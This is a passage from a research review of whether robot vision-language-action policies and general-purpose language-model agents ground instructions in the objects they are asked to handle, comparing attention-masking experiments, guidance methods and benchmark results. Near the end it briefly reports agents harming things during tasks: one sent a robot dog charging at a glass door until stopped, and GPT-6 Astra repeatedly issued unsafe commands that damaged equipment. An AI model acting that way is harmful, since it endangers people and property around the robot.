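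*D*(*l*, *s*) = (1/*d*) ‖*â*(changed) − *â*(original)‖²

where *d* is the number of values in the draft.

In all four models, naming something absent from the scene changed the drafts least, naming another visible object changed them more, and a random sentence changed them most. So the new name reaches the part of the network that produces movements. But *D* measures only how far the draft moved, so it would be just as large if the draft moved away from the milk. Jiang and colleagues also computed it on only one successful run per model.

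They then estimated how much of the action expert's input through attention comes from the instruction tokens. For π0.5, the share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it ranged from about 12% to 23%. They call this contribution weak and suggest it partly explains why the policies ignore the new name.

This evidence is less convincing than the behavioural results. An instruction has a few dozen tokens and the images have hundreds, so a quarter of the total is a lot per token. Choosing one object out of six takes less than three bits, which a small contribution could easily supply. The measure also credits the images with any information that the image tokens had absorbed from the instruction. And the shares don't track behaviour very well. π0.5's share on the real robot was barely a third of its share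 on LIBERO, but the model went for the named object almost as often.

Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the object's name stays on the tomato sauce. This example may be unrepresentative, because when Zhang and colleagues measured the same kind of attention in π0.5 for five objects, it correctly picked out all but the BBQ sauce.

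Their comparison of π0.5 before and after fine-tuning is more suggestive. Before fine-tuning, the instruction activity for "milk" looked similar in every scene. Afterwards, the activity in the middle layers was similar for all instructions given in the same scene, whichever object they named. They also split the activity into 12 components. From the second layer on, the scene explained more of every component after fine-tuning than before, and the named object explained less. This change is what one would expect from training on data in which the scene already identifies the task, but the comparison doesn't show that it causes the wrong choices.

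### Moving the object

Zhang and colleagues tested where six VLAs move the arm when the named object is no longer where it was in training. They used five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the named object and another object but kept the instruction the same, five of the models closed the gripper at the named object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the named object. π0.5 closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42, or 28 by a stricter count.

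The arm could have taken either a scene shortcut or an instruction shortcut, because in training the old place was always both where this scene's task happened and where the named object stood. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They chose combinations of scene and instruction in which the scene's usual target, the named object and the named object's training place were at three different spots.

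| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Named object's training place | Named object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA did the same thing whatever the instruction was. The three models from Physical Intelligence responded to the new name almost every time by going to where that object used to be. All six models would score equally badly on an ordinary measure of success rate.

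π0.5's row is hard to square with Jiang and colleagues' result. In these scenes a third object stands at the named object's training place, so π0.5 mostly closed its gripper on something that was neither the old target nor the new one. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials, it went for one of those two 99.5% of the time. The choice of scenes probably accounts for part of the difference. LIBERO-Object puts its targets at only two places, so the place that a policy remembers for the milk is often where the old target now stands, and both shortcuts then lead to the same wrong object. Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases. But Jiang and colleagues used every object in each scene, which should have produced many trips to a third object as well, and they report hardly any. Until somebody explains this, a robot that takes the old target shouldn't count as proof that it ignored the words.

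Next, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models could still locate a named object. They moved nine objects in turn and measured how strongly each object's name attended to the image patches that now showed it. This attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, but only 0.8 to 1.5 times the average in the four other models they measured. PaliGemma, the VLM on which all three Physical Intelligence models build, also attends to the moved object. The base version of π0.5 still does so after pretraining on robot data, but the base versions of π0 and π0-FAST do not. Those two seem to have lost the link between names and the image during robot pretraining, before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

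### Blocking one route at a time

So π0.5 directs attention to the right object but usually reaches for the wrong place. Either it doesn't use that information, or something else outweighs it. The instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens directly or through the image tokens. The image tokens attend to the instruction, which can make the patch showing the milk stand out. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the attention along it to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction. They ran 200 episodes with moved objects under each condition.

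| Route blocked | Gripper first closed on the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image tokens | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The two routes were directing π0.5's arm towards different places. The model never reached the moved object without the route through the image. When the direct route was removed instead, it reached the object more than twice as often as with both routes and completed five times as many tasks.

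The 81 successes exceed the 64 correct reaches because the first column leaves out some episodes. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's target had stood in training. A shortcut could have led the arm there, so Zhang and colleagues excluded those episodes. With them included, the correct reaches are 43 with neither route blocked, 6 with the image route blocked and 104 with the direct route blocked. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern.

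This is much stronger evidence than a probe or an attention map, because the researchers changed one connection and watched the arm change its target. They also checked that each block removed only the intended connection. In a further experiment, they gave the action tokens a different instruction from the image tokens. With the alphabet soup moved, the arm first went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes. That fell to 9 when the action tokens received an instruction about another object, or none at all. With the orange juice moved, the image tokens kept the original instruction. The arm went to a second object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes when the action tokens received an instruction about that object, and never when they received the original instruction or none. So the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens seems to carry something close to a memory of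 where the named object was during training.

Blocking only the object's name on the direct route made almost no difference, with 30 correct reaches compared with 29. The other words in the sentence exchange information with the name inside the backbone, so they can probably pass on the address when the name is blocked.

Ordinary tests don't show the effect of the direct route. With the objects in their training places, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes without that route, because both routes lead to the same spot. Nothing in the training data penalised the policy for relying on either route.

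Masking the direct route didn't help π0, which went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes, one more than before. This fits the attention measurements. π0's image tokens don't single out the named object, so the direct route has nothing to override.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Swann and others found that copying π0.5's image tokens from a run with one instruction into a run with another could redirect the arm to the first instruction's target. *VLA-Trace* found that on the original LIBERO tasks, cutting off the action expert's direct access to the instruction did little harm, while disrupting the exchange between images and words could do a great deal. Both results agree with the masking experiment. Swann's group also found the target's location in some of the later text tokens, so the two routes aren't completely separate.

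### Strengthening the words while the robot runs

If the words push the movement in the right direction but too weakly, one remedy is to push harder. Counterfactual action guidance, from Fang and colleagues, runs the policy twice at each step, with the instruction and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*(no instruction) + ω [*a*(instruction) − *a*(no instruction)]

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the arm would move 4 cm left without an instruction, towards the mug it usually takes, but only 1 cm left with the instruction "blue mug". The instruction contributes 3 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value Fang and colleagues chose for π0.5, it contributes 4.5 cm, and the arm moves 0.5 cm right, towards the blue mug.

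They tried two ways of getting the movement without an instruction. One is to give the same policy an empty instruction, which needs no training. The other is to train a second policy on images alone. On LIBERO-CF, which asks for new tasks in familiar scenes, π0.5 changed as follows:

| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Touched the named object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
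| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance with an empty instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance with a separate image-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance was better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. With the image-only policy, the robot did the old task 24.7 percentage points less often but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. In most of the runs where guidance stopped the old task, the robot did neither task properly. On a real arm, guidance raised success by an average of 17.2 points. OpenVLA-OFT gained almost nothing and completed at most 2.1% of the requested tasks. Guidance exaggerates the instruction's effect on a policy's movement, so it can do very little when that effect is small.

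Image generators that use this kind of guidance usually learn to work both with and without text by training with the text removed at random. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 that way, its success on the spatial tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance, because removing instructions at random teaches the policy to act without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same guidance on moved objects, where it didn't help. Averaged over three LIBERO-PRO suites, the share of correct reaches fell from 62.6% to 61.1%. For the alphabet soup, correct reaches fell from 21 of 50 episodes to 5, and the gripper usually closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. The guidance amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, including the object location the policy learned to associate with it. Success on the original LIBERO tasks also fell from 96.7% to 87.7%, with the largest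 drop on the long tasks.

Their own remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance, treats the two routes differently. At each step of flow matching, it predicts the velocity *v* as usual and then twice more, once with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the names of objects, and once with the action tokens unable to read the instruction. Subtracting each result from *v* gives the contribution of that route:

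*g* = *v* − *v*(image tokens can't read the names)

*d* = *v* − *v*(action tokens can't read the instruction)

It then replaces *v* with

*ṽ* = *v* + α*g* − β*d*

where α = 5 and β = 1. The direct route's contribution disappears, and the contribution through the image becomes six times as large.

In an invented example, the moved object is on the right and the predicted sideways velocity is −5, which is to the left. Without the image route it would be −6, so *g* is +1, a weak pull towards the object. Without the direct route it would be −1, so *d* is −4, a strong pull towards the old place. The new velocity is −5 + 5 + 4 = +4, so the arm goes right. If the two effects simply add up, the velocity with no instruction would be −2. Guidance on the whole instruction with ω = 1.5 would then give −2 + 1.5 × (−3) = −6.5, moving the arm faster in the wrong direction.

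On LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with moved targets, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised π0.5's correct reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues chose α and β using some of the same tasks, which inflates the result. On episodes whose tasks and starting states were not used to choose them, success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

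The method doesn't change π0.5's weights or teach it any movements, so the model must already have been able to do many of the tasks it failed. This was hard to establish from its behaviour alone.

Pathway-Separated Guidance depends on the policy having found the object. Correct reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 in 50 episodes, while those for the BBQ sauce, which π0.5's attention doesn't pick out, did not increase. Applied to π0, the method produced 6 correct reaches in 500 episodes and no successes. The target's distance from its training place also matters. For targets more than 30 cm away, the method raised correct reaches from 24% to 50%. When *g* was replaced with a push towards the object's true position, the arm reached 81% of those targets but completed only 18% of the tasks, so something besides choosing the target was going wrong at that distance. On LIBERO-CF, where the main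 problem is that the policy defaults to the scene's usual task, the two kinds of guidance performed about equally, with 18.2% success for Pathway-Separated Guidance and 17.9% for the empty-instruction version of Fang and colleagues' method.

Each decision also takes roughly 50% longer, about 0.25 seconds compared with 0.16. That is acceptable for a slow tabletop arm, but less so for a robot that has to react quickly.

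### Changing what training rewards

Guidance works around a habit that training created. LangForce, from Lian and colleagues, tries to prevent the habit with an extra term in the training objective. The ordinary imitation loss rewards the recorded movement *A* even if the policy worked it out from the scene *o* alone. LangForce also rewards the ratio between how likely the movement is with the instruction *i* and how likely it is without it. By Bayes' rule,

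log [π(*A* | *o*, *i*) / *p*(*A* | *o*)] = log *p*(*i* | *A*, *o*) − log *p*(*i* | *o*)

The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the movement and the scene than after seeing the scene alone. It is zero for a movement that would suit any instruction and high for one that shows which mug the owner asked for.

Averaged over the data, this quantity can't exceed *H*(*i* | *o*), which also limits ordinary imitation. If every scene in the data has only one instruction, this limit is zero and the extra term rewards nothing. LangForce can only make better use of ambiguity already in the demonstrations.

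Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens to the VLM and pass only those on to the part that produces movements. They train the network with the tokens in two positions. When the tokens come before the instruction, they can attend only to the images, and the network learns which movements the scene suggests. They can also attend to the words when they come after it. The robot uses only the second arrangement when it runs, so the first adds no computation then.

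The term that Lian and colleagues compute doesn't quite match the equation. It compares how well the VLM predicts the instruction from the images with and without the 64 tokens. But in this comparison the tokens come before the instruction and attend only to the images, so they can't contain anything about the instruction that the images lack. The term may instead help by continuing to train the VLM on language. After robot training, they found that their ordinary policy produced gibberish when asked a mathematical question, while the LangForce version still solved the problem.

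Whatever the reason, the policy's average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on the four SimplerEnv tasks and from 47.8% to 52.6% in the RoboCasa kitchen. Adding the 64 tokens without the new objective gave 57.5% on SimplerEnv, so most of that gain came from the objective. The most relevant test used a real arm and four vegetables, with 100 demonstrations for each vegetable in the same scene. Success rose from 71 of 120 attempts to 97. When asked to pick up a block in a colour it had not seen in training, the robot succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, up from 2 but still poor.

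The other approach is to change the data so that the same scene appears with different instructions. Fang and colleagues measured this directly, on a small scale. They gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of the usual task in each real scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative, such as taking the left-hand cup instead of the middle one. Over four alternative tasks with ten attempts each, the totals were:

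| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two extra recordings per task helped more than guidance alone, and combining the two worked best. For a robot with a known list of jobs, adding recordings is probably the remedy that takes the least work. These results don't show that the robot would follow an instruction outside the list, because the extra recordings demonstrate the same tasks that were tested.

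Engineers can also relabel recordings they already have. Jiang and colleagues describe a method called RSS, which adds new versions of the instructions to the training data and uses guidance to steer the policy away from what it would predict from the image alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with moved objects, RSS succeeded on 54.8% of the LIBERO-PRO object tasks, compared with 40.8% for Pathway-Separated Guidance and 16.6% for plain π0.5. Since RSS changes both the training and the way the policy runs, we can't tell how much the relabelling contributed. For robots that navigate, CAST generates both alternative instructions and the actions that would carry them out.

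### A benchmark where the remedies failed

Guo and colleagues tried several of these ideas on RoboFollow and got discouraging results. They used its tasks about colour, size and shape, where 16 tasks share one starting scene. First they tested whether the underlying VLMs understood that scene. On 20 questions about the objects, their colours and positions, PaliGemma got 1 right, π0.5 got 2 before fine-tuning and 3 after, and the newer Qwen3-VL-4B got 19.

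PaliGemma's score seems to understate how well it links words to objects, because its attention follows named objects when they move. A model may be able to find "the butter" and still be bad at answering questions in words. Guo and colleagues also report that about half of the episodes failed even when the fine-tuned π0.5 had answered correctly, but that figure is based on three questions.

They tried a better VLM as a remedy, attaching a GR00T-style action module to Qwen3-VL-4B. They also trained versions of it on questions and answers about pictures alongside robot demonstrations, to preserve the VLM's existing knowledge. The table gives intent scores, which don't penalise fumbled grasps, for policies fine-tuned on the colour, size and shape tasks only.

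| Policy | As in training | Objects moved | New phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5 with guidance, scale 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5 with guidance, scale 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL policy | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| The same, with general picture questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| The same, with questions about these scenes | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
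| The same, with both kinds of question | 66.6% | 2.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

The Qwen3-VL policy almost never chose correctly once the objects had moved, even though its VLM answered 19 of 20 questions. π0.5, whose VLM answered only three, chose correctly three-quarters of the time. Evidently, a policy can fail to choose correctly even when its VLM can identify what is in the picture. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the VLM, because the Qwen3-VL policy also did much worse on the tasks it had trained on, and π0.5 started from a great deal of robot pretraining.

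Guidance helped on LIBERO-CF but hurt on RoboFollow, and the number of tasks per scene is a good explanation. In a LIBERO-CF scene, the policy without an instruction reliably does the usual task, so subtracting that movement removes a specific bias. RoboFollow's scene has 16 equally common tasks, so the policy has no default movement to subtract, and the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction is mostly noise. Guo and colleagues make this argument, and it fits the finding that guidance hurt performance even on familiar tasks.

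A similar argument may apply to LangForce, which is meant for policies that neglect the words because the scene alone reveals the task. That problem hardly arises with RoboFollow, because its training data already make the words necessary. The remaining problem is the tendency to connect a whole phrase with a remembered place or movement. A movement made from memory identifies its instruction just as well as one aimed at the object in view, so LangForce's objective doesn't favor aiming at the object.

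Guo and colleagues did not test more varied layouts or Pathway-Separated Guidance, which appeared after RoboFollow. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the guidance would help π0.5 when objects move. It may not help with new phrases. If π0.5 has never connected "the red cube" with the object called "the rightmost cube" in its training, there may be no correct signal to amplify.

### More data and more context

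Physical Intelligence took a broader approach with π0.7, released in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents the model as a "steerable" general-purpose model with emergent capabilities. The stronger instruction following that Guo and colleagues mention came with richer context as well as more diverse data.

The context Physical Intelligence gives π0.7 is more unusual. It combines several recent observations with a prompt that contains much more than one sentence. While the robot runs, a higher-level policy turns the task into an instruction for the next step, and a world model turns that instruction into subgoal images of how the scene should look after the step. The prompt also specifies the desired quality and speed. During training, the same labels describe each recording's quality and speed, which presumably lets the model learn from clumsy demonstrations without copying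 their clumsiness.

The company reports on how the model performs without fine-tuning, its dexterity, its transfer between different robots, and its ability to carry out new tasks by combining what it has learned. The last is closest to what RoboFollow tests. The company calls following a prompt for a new task one of the toughest challenges in generalisation and claims only "early signs" of success.

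These results don't contradict Guo and colleagues', because Guo and colleagues fine-tuned existing policies on 16 tasks in one nearly fixed scene, while π0.7 learned from a far wider range of data. Quite possibly, guidance and better VLMs can't repair a policy after narrow training, and broad training avoids much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's link between names and objects survived its pretraining, while π0's didn't, which also suggests that the earlier stages matter a great deal. But π0.7's data and prompt changed together, so we can't tell from its results which of them made the difference. RoboFollow's moved objects and recombined phrases would be a good test of both.

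Subgoal images could help with the errors described in this section. The phrase "to the left of the plate" requires the policy to work out a position, whereas a picture of the mug there shows the position directly. If the picture matches the current scene, it also visibly conflicts with any other position the policy has memorized. But the picture still has to follow the instruction. If the owner asks for the red mug and the world model draws the blue one beside the plate, a policy that follows its subgoals perfectly will deliver the wrong mug.

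## Do general-purpose models follow words better when they drive the robot themselves?

Most of the trained policies described so far start from a model pretrained on text and images, yet they often take the wrong object. An alternative is to skip the robot training and let a general-purpose model choose the movements. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares such a model to the puppeteer of a robot body. A robot-use agent shouldn't have learned the shortcuts that repetitive demonstrations teach. If it follows instructions much better than trained policies do, perhaps general-purpose models can already ground most instructions, and robot training damages or bypasses that ability.

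Until recently, general-purpose models controlled robots too poorly to test this. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy of Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could carry out tasks with a robot dog by itself, but it got stuck on connecting to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues had several models steer a simulated arm through the LIBERO tasks, one small movement at a time. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of them. On ten of the tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% once it could move a cursor over the gripper camera's picture and look up which object was there and how far away it was, so the interface had limited performance as well as the model's own ability.

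In some of the failures, the model plainly matched the words to the wrong thing. When Berman and colleagues asked for a table marked with a blue X, Grok 4.1 Fast spotted the table's reflection in a glass door and sent a real robot dog charging at the door until someone stopped it.

### How the model moves the arm

In September 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two other models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Its lead author is also called Zhang, but this is a different group from the one that moved objects in front of π0.5.

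Each attempt begins with general advice on operating the robot, the instruction, and a short description of the task. At every turn the model receives pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and the position, angle and opening of both grippers. It receives no depth measurements or object coordinates. It replies with a single call that sets a target for one or both grippers and includes a note explaining the move. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target, plans a path and moves the arm. On the next turn, the model receives new pictures and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from its target. The attempt ends when the task succeeds, the model gives up, or it runs out of turns or movement steps.

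For "put the red mug to the left of the plate", the model might estimate the mug's coordinates from the pictures and tell the right gripper to move to ten centimetres above them. If the next picture shows the gripper too far to one side, the model can correct the target before lowering it. The model has neither SayCan's menu of skills nor the ready-made perception functions of Code as Policies, so it has to find the mug itself. Its choice is also easy to inspect, because it writes down the coordinates and the reason before the arm moves.

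Nobody trained the general-purpose models on robot data for this test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts, averaged over RoboDojo's five groups of tasks. The best of 40 trained policies, DM0.5 from the company Dexmal, reached 19.34%. GPT-5.5 reached 0.88% with the same interface as GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's result doesn't hold for general-purpose models as a class.

### Where the lead comes from

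The average combines very different results. The last column shows the highest success rate that any of the 40 trained policies reached in each group.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended, including language | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

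The open-ended group contains the tasks that depend most on words. Astra succeeded 40.0% of the time at stacking blocks from a verbal description, compared with 2.7% for the best trained policy. It succeeded 30.0% of the time at sorting objects from a description, compared with 0.7%. Its precision was poor, though. It never got all the tubes into a rack, a task DM0.5 completed 59.3% of the time.

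A task based on mahjong shows that a model can choose the right object and still fail to complete the task. The robot has to pick the tile that matches the opponent's play and add it to a row. Astra chose the right tile in a recorded attempt, but it completed the task in none of its 50 attempts. One trained policy, GalaxeaVLA, succeeded 90% of the time.

Even GPT-5.5's few successes fit this pattern. Judging from its scores on individual tasks, it succeeded in 16 of 2,100 attempts, and ten of those successes came from a single task, lifting the object named in the instruction. Its success rate on that task was 20%, not far below the 28% of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, one of the strongest trained policies. GPT-5.5 may often have identified the right object but been unable to guide the gripper to it.

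RoboDojo also has a block-stacking task that doesn't depend on a verbal description, which allows a rough comparison. On a 0-to-100 scale that gives credit for partial progress, Astra scored 88.1 on that task and 48.0 on the one with descriptions. DM0.5 fell from 21.8 to 4.8 and GalaxeaVLA from 26.5 to 0.1. The trained policies lost a much larger share of their score than Astra did when they had to use the words.

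The general model's lead on the eight open-ended tasks, 40.0% against 2.7%, may come from its ability to attempt unfamiliar tasks rather than from following words better. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, point out that the trained policies may have had no training data for these tasks. If so, the policies might have failed just as badly with no language involved. Astra also did far better than the trained policies at pushing a T-shaped block, 60.0% against 0.7%, a generalisation task that has little to do with words.

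Astra's overall lead depends on the open-ended group. Without it, the average over the other four is 23.7% for DM0.5 and 20.4% for Astra.

### A smaller gap on RoboColiseum

RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, scores instruction following, spatial reasoning and general manipulation separately. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four general-purpose models on it, giving them only the original instructions. The scores are again out of 100, with credit for completed steps. The last three rows are trained policies from the public leaderboard.

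| Model or policy | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 |
| Paimon | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
| DM0.5 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |

The instruction-following tasks ask for an object by properties such as colour, size, number or shape, and some require common sense or an understanding of the word "or". Three of the general models beat every listed policy on these tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, which ran with less reasoning than the others, beat DM0.5 but not the top two policies.

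The difference is far smaller than on RoboDojo. DM0.5, which hardly ever succeeded on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, gets most of the available credit here. It quite likely did poorly on RoboDojo more because it wasn't prepared for those tasks than because it couldn't use words. But a score of 84.4 doesn't prove understanding, because the policy could be using shortcuts learned from similar scenes.

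The spatial scores probably underestimate the general models' understanding. All four scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim. Without that task, Opus 5.5's average would be about 94.

One result does suggest a weakness in language. When Huang and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, Astra's score fell by 13 points and Opus 5.5's by 18. Changing the background and lighting lowered each score by 16 points, about as much as the rewording did. The scores don't show how often the robots took the wrong object rather than fumbling the right one. If many took the wrong object, it would be premature to call grounding solved.

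### How much of the clumsiness was the interface?

Astra's poor precision depended a good deal on the harness, the software that connects the model to the robot. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started with the harness from the first RoboDojo test and changed one part after another. They measured performance with the partial-credit score on 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks.

| Harness, with each change added to the ones above | Score |
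|---|---|
| Original, with pictures from the last two turns only | 29.7 |
| Keep every picture from the attempt | 34.7 |
| Stop each movement after about 0.8 seconds for another look | 38.0 |
| Report the gripper's real opening and contact forces | 39.8 |
| Add depth estimated from the ordinary camera pictures | 42.4 |
| Let the model run code to calculate positions, with no limit on turns | 50.3 |

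The precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1, about level with the best trained policy in the first comparison. The model's weights did not change, so Astra could control the arm more precisely than the original test showed.

Better geometric information helped the agent act on what it had already identified. Adding estimated depth cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts, although the estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres. The score on open-ended tasks also rose, from 34.4 with the original harness to 52.2 with the final one. None of the changes taught the model anything about language, so many of its earlier failures on those tasks must have had causes other than poor language understanding.

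Guo, Mo and colleagues' RoboDawn uses simpler commands, such as moving the left gripper a given distance along one axis. With Astra choosing the commands, it succeeded on 35.67% of RoboDojo attempts without a demonstration and 47.17% with one demonstration of the task in the model's input. On the four groups of tasks that weren't open-ended, it succeeded on 33.96% of attempts without a demonstration, compared with 23.7% for DM0.5. The result with a demonstration is weaker evidence about language because the demonstration also shows the robot what to do.

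Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* by letting Astra write short Python programs that move the arm, check the outcome and try again. Their system, PyRUA-Lean, succeeded on 51.6% of RoboDojo attempts without a trained policy.

Newer models have also improved. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo in Anthropic's internal tests, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. These are probably partial-credit scores, because Astra's figure is close to its score of 29.0 in the first test and well above its success rate. 易 also describes an October NVIDIA study in which Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, and outperformed several trained policies it was compared with.

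These results make it hard to argue that general models understand the task but can't carry it out. Their physical skill is still limited, but it has improved within a few months, partly through changes to ordinary software.

### Does the agent act on the object it has in mind?

In trained policies, an internal representation of the requested object often fails to control the arm. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar failure in Astra across 12 benchmarks. At every step the agent had to state its aim, such as grasping a certain cup. A second copy of Astra then compared pictures from before and after the movement and judged whether the action had achieved that aim and, if not, why.

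Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object, order or category, and the share never exceeded 3.3% on any benchmark. On most benchmarks, the most common problem was grasping the object. Three-fifths of failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, often because it caught only an edge or shut beside the object.

This is quite good evidence that Astra's stated choice of object controls the arm. But it doesn't show that the choice matches the instruction, because Du and colleagues compared each action with the agent's own stated aim. If the owner asked for the blue mug but the agent wrote "grasp the red mug" and did so, the action would count as correct.

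The judge also makes mistakes. On 400 actions that people had labelled, its labels matched theirs 79% of the time for success and 81% for the type of failure. It could easily have missed some wrong choices, though probably not enough to make them a leading cause of failure.

Two other observations support the idea that Astra usually finds the right object. Wang and colleagues watched the attempts at the 21 tasks on which their final harness scored below 50, and traced the failures to unsuitable plans, collisions, slipping grasps, and unclear prompts or scoring. Taking the wrong object isn't among their four categories. (The scoring problems matter for goals as well, since Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which some success checks contradicted the instruction.)

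Zhang and colleagues also tested Astra with every camera blocked except the one on the right wrist. When asked for a corkscrew, Astra moved that camera around the table and rejected a quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure before it found the corkscrew. It ran out of movement steps on the first attempt but succeeded when given more. A policy that reaches for the place where the corkscrew stood in training would not be expected to search like this.

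### Other explanations for the difference

The agents and the trained policies differ in several ways besides robot training. On RoboDojo, only the general models received a written description of the task and how the benchmark would score it. When the task is to lift a named object, according to the description, the robot must identify the target from the instruction and raise it by at least ten centimetres. This gave the general models the success condition, which the trained policies had to infer from demonstrations. It can't explain why the general models chose the correct object, because it doesn't reveal which one to take. On RoboColiseum, the general models had no such description and still followed instructions well.

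The agents also get more chances to correct themselves. RoboDawn's success rate on RoboDojo without a demonstration rose from 23.7% with 60 commands per attempt to 35.7% with 240. Du and colleagues found that about half of Astra's successful attempts included at least one failed action. A trained policy also takes new pictures, but it doesn't receive a written report that its last movement missed by twelve centimetres, and it can't move a camera for a better view unless it learned to from its demonstrations.

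Written reasoning probably helps too. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, RoboDawn with Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 47.0%, slightly above the trained policy π0.5 at 46.0%. When Guo, Mo and colleagues removed the reasoning, RoboDawn's score fell to 34.8%. More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Wang and colleagues scored 33.3 with Astra at low effort, 38.0 at medium and 37.4 at high.

This thinking takes time, but the RoboDojo tests hardly penalise it, because the simulator's budget counts movement and not the minutes spent waiting for the model. Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision on RoboLab-120, according to 易. In Huang and colleagues' test of ten simple instruction-following tasks, attempts averaged 32.5 minutes. π0.5 and similar policies decide in a fraction of a second. A trained policy might also do better if it had half an hour, a written description of its errors and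 many more attempts.

The agents have been tested less on real robots than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 attempts they kept was a complete success. RoboDawn did better on simple tasks, putting a block in a basket in nine of ten attempts and stacking blocks in five of ten, but it never folded a cloth neatly enough to count as a success. Zhang and colleagues had the impression that Astra interpreted tasks more reliably than it carried them out. This agrees with the simulation results, but it comes from a small and selective sample.

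A more basic problem is that π0.5 builds on PaliGemma, which is far less capable than Astra, so Astra would probably interpret instructions better even if robot training did no harm. General models also differ widely from one another. With the same RoboDawn interface and one demonstration, GPT-5.6-Luna completed 14.4% of the RoboTwin tasks and Astra completed 73.6%. The agents' results therefore can't show how much of its ability to interpret instructions a VLA lost in robot training. The better evidence of damage is still that π0 apparently lost the link between names and objects during that training.

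So far, the results suggest that the best general models can usually pick out the object a simple instruction names, and that when they control the arm through explicit targets, the arm nearly always goes for the object they chose. The results don't establish that these models can handle every relation or paraphrase, or that trained policies fail because training destroyed something.

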